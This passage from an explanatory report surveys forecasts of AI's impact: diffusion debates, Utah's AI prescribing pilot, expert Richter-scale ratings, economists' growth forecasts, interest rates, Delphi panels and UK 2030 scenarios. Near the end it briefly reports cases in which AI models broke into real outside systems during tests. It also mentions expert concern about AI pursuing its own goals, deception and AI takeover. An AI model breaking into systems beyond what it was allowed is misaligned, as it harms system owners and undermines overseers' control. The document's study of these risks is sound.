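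Some delays are also a matter of choice. Critics of bold predictions about AI and medicine often point out that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI finds new drugs. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) agree but ask what changes could speed up testing, such as wider use of computer simulation.

The argument that AI will spread slowly is least convincing in AI research, where companies face little regulation and can give their own models more of the work. Laboratories in other sciences need equipment and experiments, so the argument is more convincing for them than for AI companies, but less convincing than for hospitals.

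### Utah's prescribing pilot

In October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health can issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review described the rules in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews prescriptions for the next 400 after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample. Utah had already allowed another company's AI to renew prescriptions for nearly 200 common medicines.

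The AI may be no better with the 101st patient than with the 100th, but the state has more evidence by then, so the pace here depends on the institution rather than the technology. That evidence is still limited. If the AI made a serious mistake with one patient in a thousand, there would be only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing one in the first 100 patients and a 39 per cent chance in the first 500. That may be acceptable for a skin cream, but a state that wanted to allow AI to prescribe heart medicines in the same way would need far more patients or a longer period of full review.

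Utah's rules are based on the number of patients rather than years. A popular service could reach 500 patients in weeks, so caution need not mean decades of delay. Spreading the practice further will probably take longer, because other states would have to change their rules and insurers would have to decide who pays when the AI is wrong.

### How far AI has spread

More than a billion people use general-purpose AI. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (September 2026) gives 1.2 billion weekly users, and PPC Land reported in October that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Adding the two figures would be misleading, because many people use both and one figure is weekly while the other is monthly. In 2025 the guide suggested that ChatGPT's fast early growth came from curious people trying something new, as with Threads, a social network that started even faster and then disappointed.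 OpenAI's growth since then makes curiosity a poor explanation. However, weekly user counts don't measure how much people use AI, since they include someone who asks for just one recipe a week.

Firms have been slower to adopt AI. The US Census Bureau estimates that about 17 per cent of US firms were using it in March 2026, but it counts a company that uses AI to write an occasional advertisement the same as one that has rebuilt its whole business around it.

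Hours of use give a better idea of intensity, though the best-known estimate is old. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of work hours. The researchers calculated that this much use would raise labour productivity by between 0.125 and 0.875 percentage points. AI Futures Project objects that time is a poor measure of importance, since the average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon. Agents make it an even worse measure, because a programmer who spends five minutes instructing an agent that then works all night is counted as using AI for only five minutes.

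Revenue shows what customers think AI is worth, and it has grown very quickly. Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026) that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. In December, Fortune put OpenAI's revenue at about $50 billion a year, roughly the same as two months before. The two companies count sales through partners differently, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Their combined revenue is roughly $120 billion a year, or about 0.1 per cent of world output. That total excludes what free users gain and includes what companies spend on experiments they will later abandon.

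The Remote Labor Index measures what AI could do for a paying client. Its rise from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent in about a year is the most striking of these numbers, particularly because the index uses freelance projects that resemble real professional work. Many AI tests use less realistic tasks, and *Lab vs. Life* observes that the tasks that are easiest to test tend to be least like that work. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored only about 21 per cent in the results Anthropic published for Claude Fable 5.2, so a client's choice of model matters a great deal.

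But the index doesn't measure whether anyone has hired an AI for such projects. If 59 per cent of the results fall short of a professional's, a client who can't tell which ones has to pay somebody to check them all. The cost of checking could cancel much of the saving until the score is considerably higher.

Official productivity figures cover the whole economy, but they don't separate the effect of AI from other influences. American output per hour fell in 2022 and rose in 2023 for reasons that had little to do with AI, and swings like these could easily hide a gain as small as the one estimated for 2024. The J-curve also distorts the figures by an unknown amount. The figures can therefore rule out an enormous effect so far, but they are little help in distinguishing a small effect from none.

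Outside work, too, AI has changed little for most people. *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life" and describes a few weeks away in New England when it would have been easy not to think about it at all. The essay suggests that the whole transformation could take a century.

### What the two sides now expect

In November 2025, the two groups published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. They had found that they disagreed less about the next few years than their readers assumed. Both expected AI to stay a normal technology until "strong AGI", which they defined as systems that learn, adapt and work on their own at least as well as the best people, and do nearly everything faster and more cheaply. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their view would have failed if somebody developed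 and deployed such systems within a decade.

They doubt this will happen, because they think strong AGI would have to learn from the real world, where learning is slow. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies could only expand their use on the roads as fast as was safe. AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. On this view, progress was slow because AI needed a huge amount of experience, and it could come to need much less. Neither side can yet prove its point, but the example of teenagers does show that learning to drive doesn't inherently take twenty years.

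Another objection, from *AI is not normal technology*, is that a slow start to AI's effects wouldn't show that AI is like earlier technologies. The AI Futures Project likewise expects progress to be continuous but eventually very steep.

Part of the joint statement is already out of date. Both groups expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, but within a year of the statement AI had settled major open problems in mathematics. They also expected people to go on doing most jobs, and so far they have. Narayanan and Kapoor's framework predicts this combination of fast progress in ability and little change in employment. *AI 2027* predicts roughly the same for the period just before AI takes over AI research, so the evidence so far doesn't help much in choosing between them.

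The *AI 2027* team has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In the joint statement, the team's median dates for strong AGI ranged from 2030 to 2035, later than when it had published the scenario. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was about 65 per cent as fast as in the scenario, and raised this to about 75 per cent in July. Then METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded on 10 November that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. They now think that AI will probably be able to replace a company's entire human research staff in 2027. They also see a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all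 white-collar work before 2028, though this forecast doesn't cover how soon employers would use it.

Kapoor and colleagues published their position on the same day. They now take seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, but report that expert reviewers firmly rejected the research papers that leading agents wrote in their tests. These rejections don't necessarily contradict METR's estimate, because an AI that writes code and runs experiments can make human researchers much faster even if it can't produce a good paper alone.

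Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, that the framework holds unless there is a break such as self-improvement, and that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. The first claim should be tested soon if, as forecast, a company replaces its researchers with AI in 2027. If the resulting systems still take many years to change hospitals and building sites, Narayanan and Kapoor will have been right about diffusion. They will have been wrong on the most important point if the systems quickly find ways around the regulators, managers and training courses that slowed earlier technologies.

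## Expert ratings of AI's place in history

Narayanan, Kapoor and the *AI 2027* team have argued their positions in great detail, but they are a handful of people with strong views. To learn what a wider range of experts expect, a government has to ask them all the same question, in terms that both economists and computer scientists will understand. Researchers have mostly asked experts either to compare AI with famous inventions or to forecast ordinary economic statistics. The answers seem hard to reconcile, because experts tend to rank AI with electricity while economists expect growth to stay close to its usual rate.

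### From Post-it notes to a new epoch

The statistician Nate Silver proposed the Technological Richter Scale in his 2024 book *On the Edge*. Like the earthquake scale, it is logarithmic, so each level is supposed to be ten times as powerful as the one below and to occur about a tenth as often. The lowest levels are for ideas that hardly anyone hears about. A leading brand of windscreen wiper, for example, is a 5. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, the blogger thezvi quotes Silver's descriptions of the levels above 5.

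| Level | Meaning | Silver's examples |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | A contender for technology of the year, which disrupts its own field | Post-it notes (6.0), the video recorder (6.8 or 6.9) |
| 7 | A leading invention of the decade, with a measurable effect on everyday life | Credit cards (low 7), social media (high 7) |
| 8 | A candidate for technology of the century, which disrupts society broadly | Cars, electricity, the internet |
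| 9 | One of the most important inventions of all time | Fire, the wheel, agriculture, the printing press, nuclear weapons |
| 10 | The start of a new epoch for the whole planet | AI taking humanity's place as the dominant power on Earth |

Silver puts nuclear weapons at level 9 because they were the first invention that could destroy humanity, though he concedes that their effect on daily life isn't obvious. He is rating them by expected value, multiplying the size of each possible outcome by its probability. A 1 per cent chance of a war that killed 4 billion people would mean 40 million expected deaths, even though the most likely number was zero. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone's three-level framework puts nuclear weapons at its lowest level, because their effects were narrow.

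Silver rates the wheel and the printing press by what they have done. Counting unrealised danger is a sensible way to rank dangers, and on that basis some experts might already put AI at level 9. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than a tenth of the world's population by 2050 if AI progress is rapid, and a 1 per cent chance if it is slow.

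Silver rates blockchain in the 7s, with credit cards. The blogger thezvi thought this was absurd and ran polls that matched blockchain against several of Silver's 6s. Blockchain lost so badly that thezvi lowered it to "at best a low 6". Silver had rated the microwave oven a 6, and one rough estimate valued the time microwaves have saved people at $4.5 trillion, more than twice the market value of all cryptocurrencies at the time. These two figures measure different things, but the lower rating seems right, since blockchain has changed little outside finance.

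Two well-informed people rated a 15-year-old technology about one level apart, nominally a factor of ten. Forecasts of AI's level in 2040 can hardly be more precise than that. The labels are also loose. A "technology of the century" should appear about once a century, but cars, electricity and the internet all spread within roughly 120 years of one another.

### Who is on the panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* uses Silver's scale in the largest survey of this kind. Its first three monthly surveys included 339 experts: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry and 68 economists. The researchers wanted people a policymaker would be likely to consult, so they invited highly cited AI scientists, authors of top-rated conference papers, economists who study technology, technical staff at AI companies, and researchers at think tanks such as Brookings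 and RAND. Some invitees recommended colleagues. Sixty superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public answer the same questions. The experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each one.

The researchers listed about 4,000 potential experts, of whom 280 completed at least one survey. Some groups were more likely to respond than others. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many members work on catastrophic risks from AI, made up 14 per cent of those invited but 28 per cent of those who answered. Employees of the leading AI labs made up 18 per cent of those invited but only 8 per cent of those who answered.

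The researchers corrected for this by giving more weight to the answers of underrepresented groups, which barely changed the results. But weighting can only correct for characteristics that the researchers recorded, such as age, employer and education. Computer scientists who think the subject is overblown may not want to fill in a monthly survey about it, whatever their age or employer.

The researchers asked panellists for the probability that AI would have reached each level of the Richter scale from 5 to 10 by the end of 2040, judged by its "net impact on human society". They described each level briefly, with examples that differed slightly from Silver's. Their level 9 includes the Industrial Revolution but not nuclear weapons, so panellists had to decide whether to count disasters that might never happen. The word "net" is also ambiguous. Silver separates the size of an effect from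 whether it is good or bad, but a panellist who took "net" to mean benefits minus harms could give a low rating to an AI that cured several diseases and started a war.

For most of the panel's other questions, such as how much American electricity AI will use, the researchers can eventually compare the forecasts with data and pay prizes for accuracy. No data could settle the Richter question, so they instead offered ten $200 prizes for the most thoughtful explanations. The prizes reward people for explaining their numbers well, but there is no penalty for giving a careless number.

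### What the panel expects by 2040

Panellists first answered the question in the summer of 2025 and again in the eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, compared the ratings of people who had answered both times.

| Group | Mean level, 2025 | Mean level, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
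| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

In the 2026 survey, experts on average gave a 35 per cent chance to level 8, 24 per cent to level 9 and 11 per cent to level 10. Superforecasters gave almost the same answers. The experts' combined figure for levels 9 and 10 had risen only three points, from 32 per cent in 2025. The share of experts who considered level 8 most likely rose more, from 38 to 53 per cent among those who answered both surveys. Among superforecasters, the most common choice for the likeliest level moved from 7 in 2025 to 8 in 2026.

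About 15 per cent of participants raised their forecast by more than one level, but 11 per cent lowered it by more than one. AI improved a great deal in those nine months, so it is surprising that so many people lowered their forecasts so much. Some may have reconsidered the obstacles to using AI, and others may have forgotten how they had read the scale the first time.

The disagreement about 2040 is partly about how much impact AI has already had. In their 2025 explanations, many panellists who expected a large impact thought that AI had already reached level 7. Some argued for level 8, pointing to its effects on education, energy planning and relations between countries. Those who expected less often put current AI at level 5 or 6 and saw it as an extension of the internet. They also stressed bottlenecks. One panellist wrote that if ships everywhere became much faster, a queue at the Suez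 Canal would cost far more than it does now.

Silver's critic argued in 2024 that AI would reach level 8 even if models hardly improved again, because people would spend years learning to use the existing ones. In the same post, the critic argued that AI is unlikely to stop at level 9, since AI that important would soon help to build something smarter than people. If so, level 9 should get less probability than level 10, but the panel gave level 9 more than twice the probability it gave level 10.

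Perhaps the experts think AI can be a technology of the millennium without matching people at everything. In the same survey, the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. The survey defined AGI as AI that outperforms nine in ten professionals at nearly all the useful non-physical tasks of every desk job, at no more than five times the cost. Assuming the panel did agree by 2100, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that it would do so by 2039. Multiplying the two gives about a 20 per cent chance of agreement by 2039, well below the 35 per cent that experts gave on average to levels 9 and 10. The comparison is rough because it sets medians against an average, which a few very confident people can pull up.

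Later surveys, in May to June and June to July 2026, covered AI's risks and benefits, but the institute's summaries include no new Richter ratings. The latest ratings therefore predate the autumn's results in mathematics. The raters may also tend to be too cautious, since Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that both experts and superforecasters had expected slower progress over the previous 18 months than occurred.

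### Why the mean level is misleading

The experts' mean rating of 8.06 is slightly above electricity's level of 8, but because the scale is logarithmic, the same mean can reflect very different expectations of AI's impact. An expert who is certain that AI will be a level 8 and one who thinks it equally likely to be a 6 or a 10 both have a mean of 8. If each level represents ten times the impact of the last, a level 10 has 100 times the impact of electricity, so the second expert expects about 50 times as much impact as the first.

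The table below repeats the calculation for the experts' average answers in 2026. The remaining 30 per cent of probability lies at levels 5 to 7, but the table counts it all as level 7.

| Level | Probability | Impact, if level 8 = 1 | Probability × impact | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or below | 30% | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.2% |
| 8 | 35% | 1 | 0.35 | 2.5% |
| 9 | 24% | 10 | 2.4 | 17% |
| 10 | 11% | 100 | 11 | 80% |

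The expected impact is nearly 14 times that of a level 8 technology, which corresponds to a level of about 9.1. Level 10 accounts for 80 per cent of this, although the experts think that outcome is unlikely. Level 8, the outcome they consider most likely, accounts for less than 3 per cent. On these figures, a planner who prepared only for a technology like electricity would be ignoring nearly all of the expected impact.

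But there are good reasons not to take the figures literally. The multiplier of ten is Silver's, and the researchers told panellists only that the scale was "roughly logarithmic". Panellists presumably chose levels by comparing AI with technologies such as credit cards and electricity. Nobody knows whether agriculture mattered ten times as much as electricity, or what unit would measure this. If each level had only three times the impact of the one below, level 10 would account for a little under half of the expected impact.

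The result also depends heavily on the 11 per cent. If the experts' real view were 5.5 per cent, and the other 5.5 points belonged at level 8, the expected impact would fall by about 40 per cent. A difference of that size could come from a few enthusiasts, or from people who put some probability on every option just because it is offered.

Level 10 also covers opposite outcomes. In Silver's chart, AI at this level is about equally likely to turn out very well or very badly for humanity. Adding the two together shows how much is at stake, but not whether a government should hurry or slow down. For these reasons, the full set of probabilities is much more useful than the mean level or the expected impact.

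### A vote share reported as a probability

The researchers made a clearer mistake with another question in the first survey. They described three scenarios for what AI could do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone used it that way.

- **Slow progress:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult research problems.
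- **Moderate progress:** AI can do almost any freelance programming job of up to five days and write novels good enough to publish. Robots can do simple chores in any American home.
- **Rapid progress:** no freelance programmer can outperform AI. It can finish years of research in months or even days, and run a company as well as a highly competent chief executive.

The researchers then asked experts what percentage of panellists would, in 2030, choose each scenario as the closest match to reality. The average expert's answer for the rapid scenario was 23 per cent. When the institute first released *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* in November 2025, it reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress.

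Readers objected that a share of the vote is not a probability. Suppose one expert is sure that AI in 2030 will fall between the moderate and rapid scenarios, and that 23 per cent of the panel will choose "rapid". Another sees a 23 per cent chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will choose "rapid", and a 77 per cent chance that nobody will. Both might answer 23 per cent, but the first sees no real chance that most of the panel will choose "rapid". Similarly, someone who expects a candidate to win 55 per cent of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will be elected.

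The institute corrected the report to describe the figure as the percentage of panellists the average expert expects to choose the rapid scenario. The new description is accurate but much less interesting, because nobody can calculate the missing probabilities from the expected votes.

Some readers also complained that the slow scenario, the slowest option respondents could choose, included a lot of progress, such as household robots that make coffee. The researchers replied that they had only asked for the closest match. By December 2026 the scenario was too pessimistic in at least one respect, because in it people still made almost all scientific breakthroughs. Panellists might still choose it if they care most about robots, but they might already rule it out if they care most about mathematics.

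The Richter question asked for probabilities directly, so this mistake doesn't affect it. But the format of a question can greatly change people's estimates of unlikely events. In an earlier survey by the same institute, respondents who gave the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage gave a median of 5 per cent. Among those who instead gave odds, after seeing examples such as the chance of being struck by lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million. The format may affect AI experts less, and reaching level 10 would not necessarily mean extinction. Even so, it would be useful to know how many of them would still say 11 per cent if asked for odds.

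### What economists expect

Forecasts of growth and employment are easier to check than forecasts of AI's place in history. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (March 2026) reports a survey of 69 leading economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from mid-October 2025 to the end of February 2026 and used similar scenarios of AI progress.

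On average, economists gave a 47 per cent chance that the moderate scenario would best match the world in 2030 and a 14 per cent chance that the rapid one would, leaving 39 per cent for slow progress. They gave moderate or rapid progress a combined 61 per cent chance, close to the AI experts' 62 per cent and above the superforecasters' 55 per cent.

The researchers asked for unconditional economic forecasts, based on each person's own beliefs about AI, and conditional ones, which assumed rapid AI progress. The median economist's unconditional forecast was that the American economy would grow by about 2.5 per cent a year to 2050. Assuming rapid progress raised this to 3.5 per cent, which would make the economy 25 per cent larger in 2050 than under the unconditional forecast. But the United States has grown that fast before, most recently over the decade from 1992 to 2001, and 3.5 per cent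 is far below the growth thresholds that economists have proposed for transformative AI.

The forecasts for work changed more. In 2025, 62.6 per cent of American adults had a job or were looking for one. Economists expected this share to fall to about 58 per cent by 2050, or to 55 per cent if AI progress was rapid. They attributed about half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or roughly 10 million jobs, to AI. In that scenario, they also expected the richest tenth of Americans to own 80 per cent of the country's wealth by 2050, a share last seen in 1939.

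These figures suggest that economists are less sure about what powerful AI would do to the economy than about whether it will exist. The different groups gave similar odds to each scenario. But even when the economists assumed rapid progress, which moved their central forecast by one percentage point, their 80 per cent range for growth in 2050 ran from 1 to 7 per cent a year. A government that knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would therefore still know rather little about the economy that followed.

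### A technology of the century and ordinary growth

An expert can rank AI with electricity and expect almost normal growth without contradiction, because electricity arrived without an obvious jump in growth. Income per person in the United States has risen by roughly 2 per cent a year since the late 19th century, through electrification, cars, antibiotics and computers. Normal growth may result from one technology of the century arriving as the gains from the last one run out. If so, AI could be as important as electricity and only keep growth at its current rate.

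Small differences in growth also add up. Government and private forecasts for American growth in 2030 are mostly near 2 per cent, and the economists in the study expected somewhat more. An extra half a percentage point of growth a year from 2026 to 2040 would make the economy about 7 per cent larger, close to the eventual gain from mechanised farming. Few people looking at quarterly figures would notice the extra growth, particularly since the economists expected an ageing population, lower immigration and trade wars to slow growth at the same time. Level 8 also requires only broad disruption, much of which would not show up in GDP.

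The economists' forecast for rapid progress is harder to understand. In that scenario, AI can run companies and robots can do nearly every household and factory job faster than people, yet the economists expected growth of only 3.5 per cent. They cited the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, shortages of chips and energy, and the time it takes to build power stations. These are good reasons to expect modest growth in 2030, but much weaker ones for 2050, when firms would have had twenty years to build the power stations and could have used robots to help.

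Several economists also noted that no rich country has ever sustained double-digit growth. That record is strong evidence about technologies that help people work, but weaker evidence about machines that could replace most workers, because no country has had such machines. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, growth depends heavily on actual use, exceeding 15 per cent in 2030 when AI does a large share of office work. Some of the most optimistic respondents in the economists' study doubted that American GDP would still be a meaningful measure in such a world, partly because statisticians would have to decide whether to count economic activity in space.

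The expert panel later gave higher figures. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, a survey from June and July 2026, the median expert expected advanced economies to grow by 5 per cent a year in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, with a one-in-ten chance of at least 10 per cent. The two surveys covered different countries and partly different kinds of expert, so the gap doesn't prove that anyone changed their mind. The panel also expected American life expectancy to reach 95 by 2100 in the rapid scenario, compared with 85 if progress was slow. Yet they thought people around the world would be hardly more satisfied with their lives, so by their forecasts a technology can rank very high on Silver's scale without making people feel much better off.

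### What interest rates can tell us

Unlike survey respondents, investors lose money when they are wrong. For this reason, Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that we can learn what investors expect from AI by looking at real interest rates (interest rates minus expected inflation).

Their argument starts from why people save. Someone who expects to be ten times richer in ten years has little reason to put money aside now, and might prefer to borrow. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone in ten years has little reason to save either. If many people believed either of these things, borrowers would have to offer much higher interest to persuade anyone to lend. A standard formula expresses the first case:

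real interest rate ≈ impatience + (aversion to uneven spending × expected growth)

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later, and the aversion term measures how much they dislike having far more to spend in one year than in another. If impatience is 1 per cent and the aversion term is 1, the real rate is about 3 per cent when growth is 2 per cent and would be about 31 per cent if growth were 30 per cent. Even a one-in-ten chance of 30 per cent growth next year would add more than two percentage points to the rate for that year.

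One argument, made when long-term real interest rates were low, is that those rates showed investors did not think transformative AI, whether wonderful or disastrous, was likely within a few decades. The argument's great advantage is that it covers both extremes, which share prices can't do. It is little help in judging level 8, because half a percentage point of extra growth would move interest rates by about half a point, and many other things do that.

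The main objection is that the formula assumes everyone shares in the growth. Many people who expect powerful AI also expect to lose their jobs to it, so they have good reason to save more and to buy shares or property before their labour loses its value. If enough people did this, real interest rates could stay low even though investors expected explosive economic growth. This matters in practice because the economists themselves forecast that the richest tenth would own 80 per cent of American wealth.

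Investors may also not have considered AI at all. Chow and colleagues replied that anyone sure the market was wrong could profit by borrowing long-term at low rates, and that such trades should push rates up. But the bet is unattractive because it could lose money for years before paying off, and by then either everyone would already be rich, making the winnings less valuable, or nobody would be left to pay them.

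A moderate rise in real interest rates would also be weak evidence that investors had come to expect a transformation, because heavy borrowing can push rates up even if nobody expects growth to change. AI companies and their suppliers are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and governments borrow heavily for reasons unconnected with AI. A rise to 10 or 15 per cent, though, would be very hard to explain unless investors expected a transformation.

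## Scenarios and Delphi panels for exploring AI futures

Planners often have to act while experts still disagree about the probabilities, and sometimes they can choose sensibly without resolving the disagreement. Suppose a ministry is choosing between a large retraining scheme for office workers and a small one that it could expand later. If AI takes over most office jobs, the large scheme brings a net benefit of £10 billion and the small one £4 billion. If little changes, the large scheme loses £8 billion, while the small one still gains £2 billion because digital skills are useful anyway. The large scheme has the higher expected value only if the chance of AI taking over most office jobs is above 62.5 per cent. An adviser who puts that chance at 10 per cent and another who puts it at 50 per cent can therefore agree on the small scheme.

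Scenarios, the stories that foresight teams write about possible futures, help planners find such choices. In a Delphi study, a panel of experts answers questions anonymously over several rounds, and the experts see and respond to each other's answers. The study can show what they disagree about and why.

### A Delphi study in three rounds

Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer developed the Delphi method at RAND in the 1950s. They questioned experts separately so that nobody would defer to the most senior or confident person. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, used the method to ask 272 experts about 24 risks from AI over the next five years.

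In the first round, in September 2025, the experts rated the risks they knew about. For each one, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this once assuming that nobody took new measures against AI risks, and again assuming that governments and companies made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts". They could also explain their answers. In October, the researchers sent the experts the anonymous comments and charts of the ratings, and the experts could revise their answers. The researchers repeated this in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

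The experts could consider the comments as well as the average. Commenting on the risk that AI pursues its own goals, one expert expected that by 2030 models would complete 40-to-80-hour engineering tasks on their own, which could make sustained cyberattacks possible. Another thought that AI has no goals and that any harm would therefore come from human values in the model.

By the end, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance, on average, of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if nobody took new measures. Assuming pragmatic efforts, it put only five above 10 per cent. Under the same assumption, its estimate for dangerous capabilities, such as deception and weapons design, fell from about 22 to 12 per cent.

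A loss of $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic in these figures, so the category covers everything from a disaster on the scale of Hurricane Katrina, which cost about $125 billion, to human extinction. Saeri and colleagues also warn that the risks are probably linked, so the figures can't be combined as if they were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10 per cent each would give an 85 per cent chance of at least one catastrophe, and links between the risks would make that chance lower.

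After three rounds, the experts' typical estimates of harm were similar, but they still differed sharply over the chance of a catastrophe. They also disagreed about responsibility, and more evidence might not resolve that disagreement. Researchers can find out who is exposed to a risk, but it is partly a moral question whether a company that rents out computing power should answer for what its customers do.

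### What counts as agreement

Saeri and colleagues recorded a consensus on vulnerability or responsibility if at least 90 per cent of ratings were within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent were exactly on it. (Their supplement puts the second figure at 50 per cent.) For a high level of consensus, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, required more than 80 per cent of experts to rate at the same end of a five-point scale, either 1 or 2, or 4 or 5. If ten experts answered 4, eight answered 5 and two answered 3, they would reach a high level of consensus by the second rule and none by the first. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) lists inconsistent definitions of consensus among the common weaknesses of Delphi studies.

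Some researchers use Delphi panels to map disagreement rather than build consensus. In 2024, Ojanen and colleagues ran a panel of this kind, called a Policy Delphi, with 29 specialists in European AI policy. The panelists rated each policy's desirability and likelihood separately. Comparing the two ratings showed that the experts tended to think the policies they most wanted, such as a greater role for citizens in governing AI, were less likely to happen.

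A Real-Time Delphi has no fixed rounds. In The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024), participants could return to the questionnaire as often as they liked over about six weeks, read other people's comments and edit their own. They remained divided, with 47 per cent giving high effectiveness ratings to a governance model led by a United Nations agency and 45 per cent giving them to a decentralised AGI that nobody owns.

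The label "Delphi" is also used for much simpler studies. For *AI Skills for Life and Work* (Clemence, Lopez and Kininmonth, 2026), the research company Ipsos interviewed 22 specialists and then ran a single survey, which 18 experts answered in spring 2024. The experts agreed that British workers would need to be adaptable, but did not agree on whether technical skills would lose value relative to skills such as critical thinking. The British government published the results in January 2026, when the experts' views on AI were almost two years old.

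### Building scenarios

Herman Kahn pioneered scenario analysis at RAND in the 1960s. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) credits the oil company Shell with popularising it in business, because Shell used scenarios to cope with the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors did. Shell's success is weak evidence that the method usually works, since companies that got nothing from their scenarios had less reason to publicise them.

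A team usually starts by listing the factors that could shape the future it is studying. Fairly certain trends, such as an ageing population, go into every scenario. Factors that are both important and highly uncertain become the "critical uncertainties". The team then combines their possible outcomes, drops combinations that contradict themselves, and writes a story about each of the rest. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four combinations, but five give 32. That is too many stories for most readers, so the team also has to decide which futures to leave out.

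That choice can produce scenarios that differ only in degree, such as slow, medium and fast progress in AI. Jim Dator of the University of Hawaii wanted futures that differed in kind. *Alternative Futures at the Manoa School* (Dator, 2009) describes how he collected images of the future from government plans, science fiction, opinion polls and students, and found that nearly all fell into four groups. The table applies these groups to schools in 2050.

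| Future | Main idea | What schools might be like |
|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | The economy keeps growing, and institutions exist to help it grow | AI tutors raise exam results and prepare pupils for better-paid jobs |
| Collapse | Society breaks down or returns to a simpler way of life | Computing is scarce, and teachers work from books |
| Discipline | People put survival, fair shares or fundamental values ahead of growth | Parents and governments restrict AI so that children learn to think for themselves |
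| Transformation | Technology changes society, and perhaps people, beyond recognition | Few jobs need people, and schools have to find another purpose |

A planner who compares only business as usual with transformation is mostly asking how powerful AI will become. In a discipline scenario, AI may become powerful and people decide not to use it. People do sometimes give up technologies that work, as Germany did when it closed its last three nuclear power stations in 2023. In a collapse scenario, AI might stop working, and a school system that had replaced its teachers with it would be in trouble.

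In Dator's workshops, each group has to accept the future it is given and work out how to live well in it. Participants list which of today's problems have gone and which new ones have appeared. They propose five things to do now to bring about the parts they like, and five to prevent the parts they don't. Dator insists that none of the four futures is a best or worst case. Some people would welcome a simpler life after a collapse, for example.

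He also claims that all four futures are equally probable in the long run, which is harder to accept. Each gets 25 per cent because he sorted futures into four groups. If he had divided collapse into extinction and a new dark age, the same reasoning would give each of five futures 20 per cent and raise the total for collapse to 40 per cent. His claim makes more sense as advice to give each future equal attention in a workshop.

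### The UK's five scenarios for 2030

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) wrote its scenarios quickly to inform the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in November 2023. It consulted more than 70 experts for the scenarios and a related paper on risks. GO-Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024) uses five critical uncertainties: how capable AI is, who controls and can access it, how safe it is, how much people use it, and how far countries cooperate. GO-Science scored each scenario from 1 (low) to 5 (high). The last row of the table is a rough judgement of the position in December 2026.

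| Scenario | Capability | Access | Safety | Use | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Unpredictable Advanced AI:** anyone can obtain powerful but unreliable models | 5 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **AI Disrupts the Workforce:** companies automate jobs with narrow systems, and the public objects | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| **AI "Wild West":** many groups run moderately capable systems, and misuse grows | 3 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
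| **Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge:** very general systems spread fast, and one may be impossible to test fully | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| **AI Disappoints:** progress is slow, and investors lose interest | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| *December 2026* | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The AI Disappoints scenario already looks wrong about capability, given what AI has done in programming and mathematics. The score for safety is low because of events such as those in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), which describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during tests. The score for use is in the middle because AI has spread much further among individuals than among firms.

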